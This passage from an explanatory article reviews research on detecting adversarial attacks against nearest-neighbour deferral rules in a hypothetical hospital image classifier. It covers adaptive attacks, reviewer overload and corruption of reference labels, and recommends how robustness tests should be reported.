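A hospital that has never seen an attack could easily choose the wrong layer, because the last layer catches the most natural errors but is also where the iterative attack does the most damage. It could instead check the last layer for natural errors and a middle layer for attacks, though two checks would produce more false alarms. The figures for natural errors probably overstate how well the check catches them, because they include images with added random noise, and the researchers note that many of the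 resulting errors were easy to catch.

Attacks were harder to detect when the true class and the predicted class looked alike. The score easily detected an attack that made the network classify a bikini as a pomegranate, but not one that made it classify a Greater Swiss Mountain dog as a Bernese mountain dog. X-rays of healthy and slightly collapsed lungs also look alike, so attacks on them may be hard to detect.

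### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, avoid choosing a single layer. Their method, DkNN, works as follows:

1. In each layer of the network, find the 75 training examples with the most similar features.
2. For each possible label, count how many of these neighbours, over all the layers, have a different label.
3. Turn the count into a p-value, as in conformal prediction, by finding the share of calibration examples with a count at least as high.
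4. Predict the label with the highest p-value, and call this p-value the prediction's credibility.

The count for a hypothetical label is its kDN multiplied by k and summed over the layers. Suppose the altered cat has the neighbours in the table above, ten in each of three layers. The count for "cat" is 0 + 4 + 10 = 14, and the count for "dog" is 10 + 6 + 0 = 16. DkNN correctly predicts "cat" because its count is lower. If only 15 of 750 calibration images have a count of 14 or more, the credibility is 0.02, and a hospital would defer the image.

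Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on three image collections. The table shows accuracy on altered images, first for the ordinary network and then for DkNN.

| Images | FGSM | BIM | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 27.1% → 54.9% | 0.7% → 16.8% | 0.7% → 94.4% |
| House numbers | 9.3% → 28.6% | 4.7% → 17.9% | 4.7% → 80.5% |
| Traffic signs | 12.3% → 22.3% | 6.5% → 13.6% | 3.0% → 74.5% |

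On unaltered images, the two differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. DkNN did best against CW, which left more of the neighbours in the original class. It still misclassified most of the BIM images, so its value for deferral depends on whether those errors have low credibility.

Most altered traffic signs had a credibility below 0.5, while the ordinary network's confidence in its wrong answers on FGSM and BIM images was often above 0.9. But a cut-off of 0.5 would reject far too many ordinary images. Credibility is a p-value, so up to about half of them fall below 0.5 by design, and *AdvKnn* (2019) measured 47.5% in one test. To keep false alarms to about 10%, a hospital would need a cut-off near 0.1, but Papernot and McDaniel don't give a detection rate for a cut-off that low. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) found that credibility also failed against an attack designed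 for DkNN unless the cut-off rejected many clean images.

Counting neighbour disagreement over several layers also seems to help with novel inputs, which a count in a single layer can miss. When Papernot and McDaniel showed letters to the digit classifier, its credibility averaged 6%, while the ordinary network's confidence averaged 33%.

### BAARD

Chang, Dost and colleagues (2023), in *BAARD*, combine three tests, named after a method that chemists use to decide whether a model applies to a new compound:

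- Applicability measures how far any single feature is from its average for the predicted class, in standard deviations, and takes the largest value.
- Reliability is the average distance to the nearest training examples of the predicted class (five of them, for images).
- Decidability compares the classifier's probability for the predicted class with the probabilities it gives that class for the input's nearest training examples of any class (100 of them, for images).

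Decidability is the measure most similar to prediction disagreement, but it uses the classifier's outputs for the neighbours instead of their labels. Suppose the network gives the altered cat a 0.95 probability of being a dog, and gives its neighbours an average dog probability of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The decidability score is then (0.95 − 0.05) / 0.05 = 18, which is very unusual.

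A logistic regression combines the three scores. It learns from both ordinary and altered examples, so a hospital would have to generate some attacks to train it.

The table shows the share of altered inputs that BAARD detected at a false-alarm rate of 5%. APGD is an improved version of PGD. The researchers chose the weaker setting so that at least 95% of attacks fooled the classifier. For APGD, the stronger setting at least doubled the permitted change and left visible traces.

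| Data | Attack | Weaker | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | APGD, limit on each pixel | 84.4% | 92.8% |
| Handwritten digits | APGD, limit on total change | 61.2% | 82.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | APGD, limit on each pixel | 35.4% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | APGD, limit on total change | 16.4% | 96.1% |
| Banknote measurements | PGD | 87.0% | 100.0% |
| Breast cancer measurements | PGD | 21.8% | 7.6% |

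On photographs, BAARD caught nearly all the strong attacks but few of the weak ones, which a person is least likely to notice. Odds, a detector that adds noise to an input and checks how the network's outputs change, had the opposite weakness. When attacks were limited in how much they could change each pixel, it caught 95.2% of the weaker attacks on CIFAR-10 but only 0.2% of the stronger ones. The breast cancer result is the most worrying for a hospital that uses tables of test results, because 7.6% is hardly above the false-alarm rate. The researchers removed misclassified images before running the image tests, so the 5% false-alarm rate in those tests applies only to images that the network got right.

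Chang and colleagues also ran each test separately. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on total change, the AUC of decidability alone fell below 0.5 for the stronger attacks, meaning the altered images looked more normal than the unaltered ones. The researchers attribute this to the network becoming more confident in its wrong answer as the change grows. The neighbours may also contribute, since a large change can move an image's features close to those of the wrong class. The combined test still worked because the applicability score rose at the same time. This further supports pairing neighbour disagreement with a separate check on how unusual the input is.

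### Deep neural rejection and FADER

Deep neural rejection, from Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2020), in *Deep neural rejection against adversarial examples*, replaces the neighbours' vote with a score that fades with distance. It trains a support vector machine, a classifier that compares an input with stored examples, on the features of each of three layers. Another support vector machine combines the results. Each stored example contributes to the score in proportion to:

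exp(−γ × distance²)

With γ = 1, an example at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 3 about 0.0001. An input far from all stored examples therefore gets little support for any class. The system rejects an input if its highest class score is below a cut-off, which the researchers set to reject 10% of unaltered images.

Comparing every input with so many stored examples takes time and memory. *FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2022) replaced the support vector machines with small networks that learn a fixed number of reference points. On CIFAR-10, this cut the stored examples from 25,555 to 1,000 and their memory use from 311 to 22 megabytes. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.3% to 89.2%. The speedup was smaller, at most 3.46 times across the systems tested.

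Sotgiu and colleagues tested their system against attackers who knew about it, while Crecchi and colleagues also tested attackers who didn't. They kept the 10% rejection rate on unaltered images. They counted the system as correct on an altered image if it either rejected the image or labeled it correctly, so this score is not a detection rate.

Small changes to the images made the defended systems more successful, because the altered images landed in regions with few stored examples and the systems rejected them. Larger changes moved the images into another class, where the systems accepted them. On handwritten digits, the largest changes by attackers who didn't know the defence moved the images past the wrong class into empty regions, and three of the four systems rejected more of them again. A hospital that tests only one strength of attack could easily miss the range where its rule fails.

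### Evaluations since 2025

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why the choice of layer matters so much. The study measured how a change to an image grows from one layer of a network to the next, comparing attacks with harmless transformations in 12 combinations of data set and network. On average, growth between layers exceeded the harmless range at least once for 87.5% of attacked images and 3.6% of harmlessly transformed ones. A single step between layers accounted for about 70% of an attack's total growth on average. If the neighbours follow the same pattern, they keep their original class for several layers and then change abruptly, so a check on one layer works only if that layer comes before the jump.

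These measurements need the original image, which a hospital wouldn't have. Yun and colleagues built a detector that instead tries to reconstruct a network's middle layers from its last one and treats large errors as a warning. It also measures how much the output changes when the image changes slightly. It needs no reference set, and the researchers criticise detectors like DkNN for the computation their neighbour search requires.

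*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests a nearest-neighbour detector on CIFAR-10. Its AUC was 0.982 against PGD and 0.972 against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, but lower against FGSM (0.880) and Square (0.888), an attack that doesn't use gradients. A detector with a high AUC can still have a modest detection rate at a usable cut-off. BAARD had an AUC of 0.93 on the digit attack but caught only 61.2% of the attack examples.

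Results also vary greatly between attacks. *KoALA* (2025) presents a detector that checks whether different similarity measures agree on a label. Its best version caught 69% to 74% of the images from three attacks, with 87% accuracy on clean images. Feature squeezing, an older method in the same comparison, caught every PGD image but only 5% of the FGSM ones. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports that its detector caught 97.2% of PGD images and 96.3% of CW ones, while a competing detector caught 95.3% of PGD images and 59.9% of CW ones. A hospital would have to compare detectors at the same false-alarm rate, since a detector can catch more attacks simply by flagging more images.

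Carrara and colleagues' 2018 results remain the most direct evidence on prediction disagreement because newer detectors use other scores. The attacks used in the 2018 tests are old, so a hospital should repeat the tests with current ones.

### Are hard inputs easier to attack?

Mayo and colleagues measured how accuracy falls as an attack gets stronger. They found that images people recognise slowly are generally less robust, and that defences improve robustness much more on easy images than on hard ones. Standard test sets contain mostly easy images, so published results may overstate how well a defence protects the hard cases that matter for deferral.

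One likely reason is that hard inputs tend to lie near the boundary between classes, so a small change can move them across it. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) tested this with artificial drawings of curves, for which the researchers could estimate the distance to the true boundary. Of the drawings that the classifiers got wrong, 53% were very close to that boundary, compared with 6% of ordinary drawings. Label errors may also contribute. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), most of the images that were hardest under PGD attack were ambiguous or mislabelled.

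Some theory also supports this. For a simple linear classifier, *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) derives that an attack widens the gap in gradient size between hard and easy examples, and that the increase grows with difficulty and with the size of the permitted change. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) cites studies that predict which images an attacker can alter successfully within a given limit.

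Easy inputs can also be attacked, however, though they mostly just require larger changes. Even the weaker attacks on BAARD's image classifiers succeeded at least 95% of the time on images the classifiers had got right.

A hardness threshold can fail to send the most vulnerable inputs to a person, because the system scores each input after the attack has altered it. In a two-class problem, if the attack flips a correct prediction and leaves the neighbours unchanged, prediction disagreement goes from d to 1 − d. An easy image goes from 0 to 1, so the system defers it. A hard image with a disagreement of 0.6 drops to 0.4, so a system with a cut-off at 0.6 accepts the altered version, although it would have deferred the original.

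In the invented table of 1,000 patients, the classifier was right about 930. Suppose an attacker flips all 930 predictions without changing any neighbours, and the hospital defers at 0.6 or above. The hospital would defer 875 of these patients and accept the flipped predictions for the other 55, who are exactly the ones it would have deferred without the attack. An attacker who picks the inputs that need the smallest change would tend to pick these patients, even if he knows nothing about the rule.

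Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 would reduce the 55 to 25, but would add 80 reviews per 1,000 patients when there is no attack. With five neighbours, adding a cut-off on neighbour entropy that defers every three-to-two split would have the same effect. The 55 and the 25 are best-case figures because they assume the neighbours keep their original class. If the hospital looks for neighbours in a layer where the attack has already moved the image, it can also accept altered versions of easy cases.

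## Testing against attacks aimed at the hardness check

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence, so here the attacker knows the deferral rule as well as the classifier. The attack can have one of three aims:

- to get a wrong decision accepted, by altering an input so that the classifier errs while the hardness score stays low
- to overwhelm the reviewers, by altering many inputs so that their scores rise above the cut-off
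- to corrupt the reference set, by changing stored labels so that later patients get the wrong scores

A hospital should test for each aim separately, because protecting against one can make another easier to achieve. For example, a lower cut-off catches more altered images, but it also lets a smaller alteration send an image to review.

### Getting a wrong decision accepted

With five neighbours and a cut-off of 0.6, the attacker needs only three neighbours to agree with the wrong prediction, because prediction disagreement is then 0.4, below the cut-off. Nobody seems to have published an attack on this exact rule. The closest test is in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, where Sitawarin and Wagner attacked DkNN, the method that counts disagreeing neighbours over several layers of a network.

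Neighbour counts are hard to attack because they have no useful gradient. A count stays the same until one neighbour replaces another, and then it jumps. Papernot and McDaniel had tested their own method with an adaptive attack that made an image resemble one from another class in the network's first layer. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced the jumps with a smooth approximation and attacked all the layers together. They assumed the attacker knows the network, the stored examples, k and the calibration set. The table gives their results on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

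| Attack | DkNN's accuracy | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 0.66 |
| Earlier attack, at most 0.2 per pixel | 88.9% | 0.08 |
| New attack, at most 0.2 per pixel | 17.4% | 0.10 |
| New attack, average total change 2.2 | 0.0% | 0.05 |
| New attack, average total change 3.4 | 0.6% | 0.38 |

The second and third rows have the same limit on the change, so DkNN seemed strong against the earlier attack mostly because that attack was weak. The last two rows matter more for deferral. A cut-off on credibility would probably catch most of the images with the smaller change. With about 1.6 times as much change, the average credibility was 0.38, and a cut-off near 0.1 would presumably miss many images. Some of the altered digits would also confuse a reviewer, such as a 4 whose top had closed so that it resembled a 9.

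A plain nearest-neighbour classifier on raw pixels was harder to fool. The attack reduced its accuracy from 95.7% to 9.9%, but the average total change was 6.6. A network can turn a small change in the pixels into a large change in its features, whereas the distance between raw images changes only as much as the pixels do. Raw pixels often give poor neighbours for X-rays, so searching in more robust features may work better. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) suggests taking such features from networks trained on attacked images or networks trained without labels.

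### How the number of neighbours matters

With a larger k, the attacker has to change more neighbours. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017), by Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, examines how large k has to be. It measures robustness as the distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier would label differently. If k stays fixed while the number of stored examples grows without limit, this distance shrinks to zero wherever the classes overlap.

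Suppose 30% of the patients with a certain kind of record need a bed. About 16% of groups of five such patients have a majority labelled "bed". As the hospital stores more patients, a record's five nearest neighbours get closer to it, so a tiny change to the record is enough to give it five different neighbours. After a few such changes, the attacker will probably find five with a "bed" majority. With 101 neighbours, fewer than one group in 50,000 would have a "bed" majority.

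The neighbours' vote can still be quite accurate in such a region, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is robust. If k, the number of neighbours, grows fast enough as the hospital stores more patient records, the vote becomes about as robust as the Bayes-optimal classifier. But Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri consider the required k too large for practical use.

Deferral helps somewhat because it removes patients whose neighbours disagree. If the hospital deferred every patient with any disagreement, the attacker would need all five neighbours to be labelled "bed", which happens in only 0.24% of sets. The classifier would also have to predict "bed" at the same point. However, with a fixed k and enough stored patients, a suitable set of neighbours still exists close by.

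Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri propose deleting stored examples until those with different labels are far apart, then classifying each new case by its single nearest neighbour. On three data sets, this method resisted attacks about as well as or better than ordinary nearest neighbours and a version trained on attacked examples. But cleaning the reference set for prediction disagreement would remove the neighbourhoods with mixed labels, making ambiguous patients look easy. A hospital would need to leave that set uncleaned and use a second, cleaned set for the check against attacks.

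### What a claimed detection rate implies

A rule can look robust merely because the attack used to test it was weak. Tramèr (2022) provides a way to check for this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He proves that anyone with a detector robust to changes of size ε can build a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2.

A detector here means a classifier that can also reject inputs, so a classifier with a deferral rule counts as one. It is robust on an image if it classifies the original correctly and never accepts a wrong label for any version altered by up to ε. Suppose an attacker has altered an image by up to ε/2. The new classifier handles the altered image in two steps:

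1. Run the detector on the image. If it accepts, output its label.
2. If it rejects, search all the images within ε/2 of this one for an image that the detector accepts, and output that image's label.

The search always finds an image that the detector accepts, because the original is within ε/2 of the altered image and the detector accepts it. The label it returns is also correct. The image found is at most ε/2 from the altered image, which is at most ε/2 from the original, so it is at most ε from the original, and the detector never accepts a wrong label within that distance. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

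The search would take far too much computation to be practical. But it needs no extra training data, and the evidence so far suggests that data limits robust classifiers more than computation does. Robust detection at ε should therefore be about as surprising as robust classification at ε/2, which researchers have tested much more thoroughly.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One paper claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs for a total change of up to 2.9. This implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy for a change of up to 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only a few fixed attacks. The argument doesn't prove the claims false, but stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors.

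A hospital can check its own results the same way, using Tramèr's bound:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-alarm rate + share of attacks missed + ordinary error rate)

In the invented table of 1,000 patients, the rule defers 10% of patients and the classifier is wrong about 7%. If the rule missed 5% of altered images in a test, the bound on accuracy at half the change would be 78%. If the best classifiers for similar images don't reach that accuracy, the hospital's attack was probably too weak. The share missed must also cover every change up to the limit, because an attacker who can make a large change can also make a small one. BAARD missed many weak attacks on photographs but caught the stronger versions.

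In current defences with mathematical guarantees, the option to reject roughly doubles the change that a system can withstand, which closely fits the factor of two. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr cites a classifier with 39% guaranteed accuracy for changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, and a detector with 37% for changes of up to 8/255.

### When abstaining makes a larger difference

Tramèr's result concerns attackers limited only by the size of the change. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can move an image's internal features any distance, but only in a random direction. This setup represents how networks magnify small changes to an image.

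If a classifier must always answer, then wherever its boundaries lie, there is at least one class for which this attack works on almost every example with a probability of nearly one half or more. Every point in an enormous ball around the data in feature space has a label, so at least one class covers no more than half of the ball. If the attacker moves an example of that class far enough in a random direction, the example lands at an effectively random point, which has another label at least half the time.

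Balcan and colleagues instead use the label of the nearest stored example if it is within a distance τ, and otherwise answer "don't know". Most of the space then has no label, so the attacker succeeds only by passing within τ of a stored example from the wrong class. The chance of this is at most:

m × (cτ / (r√(1 − n₃/n₂)))^(n₂ − n₃)

Here m is the number of stored examples, r is the distance from the original to the nearest stored example of another class, n₂ is the number of features, n₃ is the number of independent random directions available to the attacker, and c is a constant. Suppose the fraction in brackets is 0.5, with 10,000 stored examples and one random direction. The bound is practically zero with 512 features, but with three features it is 2,500, which is no limit at all because a probability can't exceed 1. The guarantee is therefore more relevant to image features than to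 short patient records.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 using 512 features that a network learned with the labels. Error rates are shares of all images, and deferred images don't count as errors.

| Rule | Unaltered images deferred | Errors without attack | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, always answers | 0% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Nearest neighbour within 3 | 0.0% | 5.7% | 60.5% |
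| Nearest neighbour within 2 | 0.0% | 5.7% | 33.4% |
| Nearest neighbour within 2, after removing stored examples close to another class | 3.3% | 4.1% | 4.8% |

The researchers calculated the best possible attack exactly, so a weak attack can't explain these results. But the random direction is a strong assumption, and Sitawarin and Wagner's attack chose its direction. The results mainly support adding a limit on neighbour distance to the cut-off on disagreement. A rule that defers only images near a class boundary would fail, because this attacker can move an image far past the boundary, where prediction disagreement can also be low.

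*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that either abstains or gives a prediction with a reliability radius η. Each prediction is guaranteed to be correct for the original input as long as the attacker altered that input by less than η.

Suppose a single cut-off on oxygen level determines whether a patient needs a bed. Suppose also that every stored patient at 90 or below needed a bed, every one at 94 or above went home, and none fell in between. The cut-off could then be anywhere between 90 and 94. For a patient at 97, every possible rule predicts "home" and would still do so if her level were as low as 94, so her reliability radius is 3. For a patient at 92, the possible rules give different predictions, so the learner abstains. The researchers prove that no other learner can guarantee a larger radius at any point.

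The guarantee assumes that the true rule belongs to the family under consideration and that the stored labels follow it exactly. One mislabelled patient at 97 would leave no cut-off that fits the data. Overlapping classes also break the assumption, although the paper extends its results to data that no rule in the family fits perfectly. An attacker can also force an abstention by changing a reading of 95 to 93. The researchers therefore separately measure how many inputs keep their guarantee after any permitted change. For a hospital, this indicates how easily someone could overload its reviewers.

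### Overwhelming the reviewers

An attack that the hardness check catches still takes up a reviewer's time. Suppose a hospital sees 200 patients a day, defers 20 of them and can review 30. An attacker flips the predictions for 20 easy images a day without changing their neighbours, so all 20 get a score of 1 and the queue grows to 40. If reviewers take the highest scores first, they see the 20 altered images and the 10 other patients with scores of 0.8 or more. The 10 patients with a score of 0.6 go back to the classifier, which is wrong about four of them, although nobody altered their images. Ranking the queue by score normally works well, but reserving some reviews for each score level would limit the damage from this kind of attack.

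If a system has several reviewers, an attacker can also choose who gets the extra work. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) defines two attacks on systems that learn who should decide each case. The first sends a case to anyone but the best decision-maker, and the second sends it to a particular expert. A specialist paid per case could profit from the second if an accomplice steered patients to her.

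Montreuil and colleagues report that existing systems are highly vulnerable to both attacks. Their defence, SARD, trains the routing rule against the worst change within a set limit, and they report that it held up well in their tests. But they define both attacks using the decision-makers' performance on the original input, so only the routing rule receives the altered one. In a hospital, the classifier would receive the altered X-ray too, so a test should give it to both the classifier and the routing rule.

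Many evaluations count every rejected attack as a success for the defense, which hides how easily an attacker can cause rejections. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with CCAT, an earlier method that rejects images it classifies with low confidence. CCAT rejected 1.8% of unaltered handwritten digits. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.4, its robust accuracy was 75.5%, counting rejected attacks as successes. But changing each pixel by at most 0.02 was enough to make CCAT reject 99.3% of the digits.

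Chen and colleagues therefore charge for rejections. An accepted error costs 1, and rejecting an image altered by r costs an amount that never increases with r. They use two versions, where ε is the largest permitted change:

- step cost: 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, and 0 otherwise
- ramp cost: (1 − r/ε)ᵗ

With a ramp of t = 2, the loss is 1 for rejecting an unaltered image, 0.25 for rejecting one altered by half the limit, and 0 for rejecting one altered by the full limit. The total robust loss is the highest loss an attacker can cause on each image, averaged over all images.

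Their method, CPR, searches for a small further change that would flip the prediction, and rejects the image if it finds one. The table compares CPR with CCAT and a confidence cut-off, and lower values are better. CPR and the confidence cut-off both use a network trained with TRADES, a standard way of training on attacked images.

| Images | Method | Loss if rejecting altered images is free | Loss if rejecting changes up to 5% of the limit costs 1 |
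|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | CCAT | 0.168 | 0.926 |
| Handwritten digits | Confidence cut-off | 0.060 | 0.061 |
| Handwritten digits | CPR | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| CIFAR-10 | CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Confidence cut-off | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| CIFAR-10 | CPR | 0.429 | 0.429 |

A loss of 0.429 is still high, and it rose to 0.781 when the researchers doubled the permitted change on CIFAR-10. CPR also did worse than the confidence cut-off on digits with the ramp cost at t = 2 (0.130 against 0.075), because it tends to reject large changes that a classifier could handle. It also runs the network forwards and backwards ten times for each photograph.

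CPR doesn't use stored neighbours, so its results are only indirect evidence about hardness scores, but the cost measure applies to any deferral rule. A hospital can look for the smallest change that pushes each accepted image's score over the cut-off. In the invented table, 80 patients have a score of 0.4, so replacing one agreeing neighbour with a disagreeing one would send each of them to review.

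### Corrupting the reference labels

An attacker who can edit the stored labels doesn't need to alter new images. Suppose the classifier wrongly predicts "home" for a patient whose five nearest neighbours all needed a bed. Her prediction disagreement is 1, so she goes to review. If the attacker changes three of the five labels to "home", the score falls to 0.4 and the hospital accepts the wrong prediction. The same edits near patients with correct "home" predictions can only lower their scores. To send those patients to review, the attacker would change nearby "home" labels to "bed".

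If the reference set is separate from the training data, the classifier's overall accuracy stays the same, so testing the classifier alone would not reveal the problem. A test that flips labels only at random will also make the rule look safer than it is, because the damage depends heavily on which labels change. If 10% of all labels flipped at random in a two-class problem, a patient with five agreeing neighbours would have only about a 0.9% chance of reaching a score of 0.6, but three well-chosen edits can change the decision about a particular patient.

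Looking for stored examples with high kDN can reveal a single wrong label among correct ones. But if the three edited patients are among each other's five nearest neighbours, each has two neighbours with the same wrong label, and their kDN is only 0.6. Many genuine borderline patients have the same score. Comparing the reference set with a protected copy would detect deliberate edits more reliably.

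A copy doesn't help if the wrong labels arrive with new cases. If the hospital adds the classifier's accepted decisions to the reference set, one accepted error becomes a neighbour that supports the next error. The hospital should add only labels from later outcomes or from reviewers who decided independently.

Attackers can also spoil the data with correctly labelled examples. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) describes "data nullification", where attackers imitate legitimate examples so closely that the two classes overlap. If spammers do this to an email filter, new emails will have both spam and legitimate neighbours, and retraining on the same features won't separate the two classes. Sethi and Kantardzic argue that it can be worth making a classifier slightly easier to evade if this keeps attacks recognisable afterwards.

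Attackers may first probe a system and then design their inputs to avoid its monitoring, so a normal deferral rate is weak evidence that no attack is under way.

### What a test should report

The table shows three tests on the 1,000 invented patients, with a cut-off of 0.6 and 200 patients a day. The second row uses the attack from the previous section, which flips all 930 correct predictions without changing the neighbours. In the third row, the attacker also changes the neighbours of 350 patients whom the rule would otherwise have deferred.

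| Test | Deferral rate | Accepted error | Accepted errors per 1,000 patients | Reviews per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10% | 2.8% | 25 | 20 |
| Attack that ignores the rule | 92% | 100% | 80 | 184 |
| Adaptive attack | 57% | 100% | 430 | 114 |

Both attacks make every correct prediction wrong, so the error rate among accepted predictions is 100% in each. A test should therefore also report accepted errors as a share of all inputs, which is over five times as high under the adaptive attack as under the other. It should give the deferral rate separately for unaltered and altered inputs.

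The count of accepted errors should be based on the strongest attack on each input. Chen and colleagues do this by running several attacks and counting an input as a failure if any of them succeeds. On photographs of house numbers, CPR's robust accuracy was 71.1% under AutoAttack but 62.9% under the best attack designed for CPR. The hospital should repeat the test for several sizes of change to the input and state what it assumes the attacker knows.

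Attacks that try to cause deferrals need their own test, because tests based on attacks that try to get errors accepted will underestimate the reviewers' workload. The report should give the smallest input change that triggers a deferral and compare the number of reviews per day with the reviewers' capacity. It should also state how often reviewers are right about altered inputs and how many wrong decisions result when the queue is full. For the reference set, the hospital can report how many labels of their choice an attacker would have to change to get a given share of the classifier's errors accepted.
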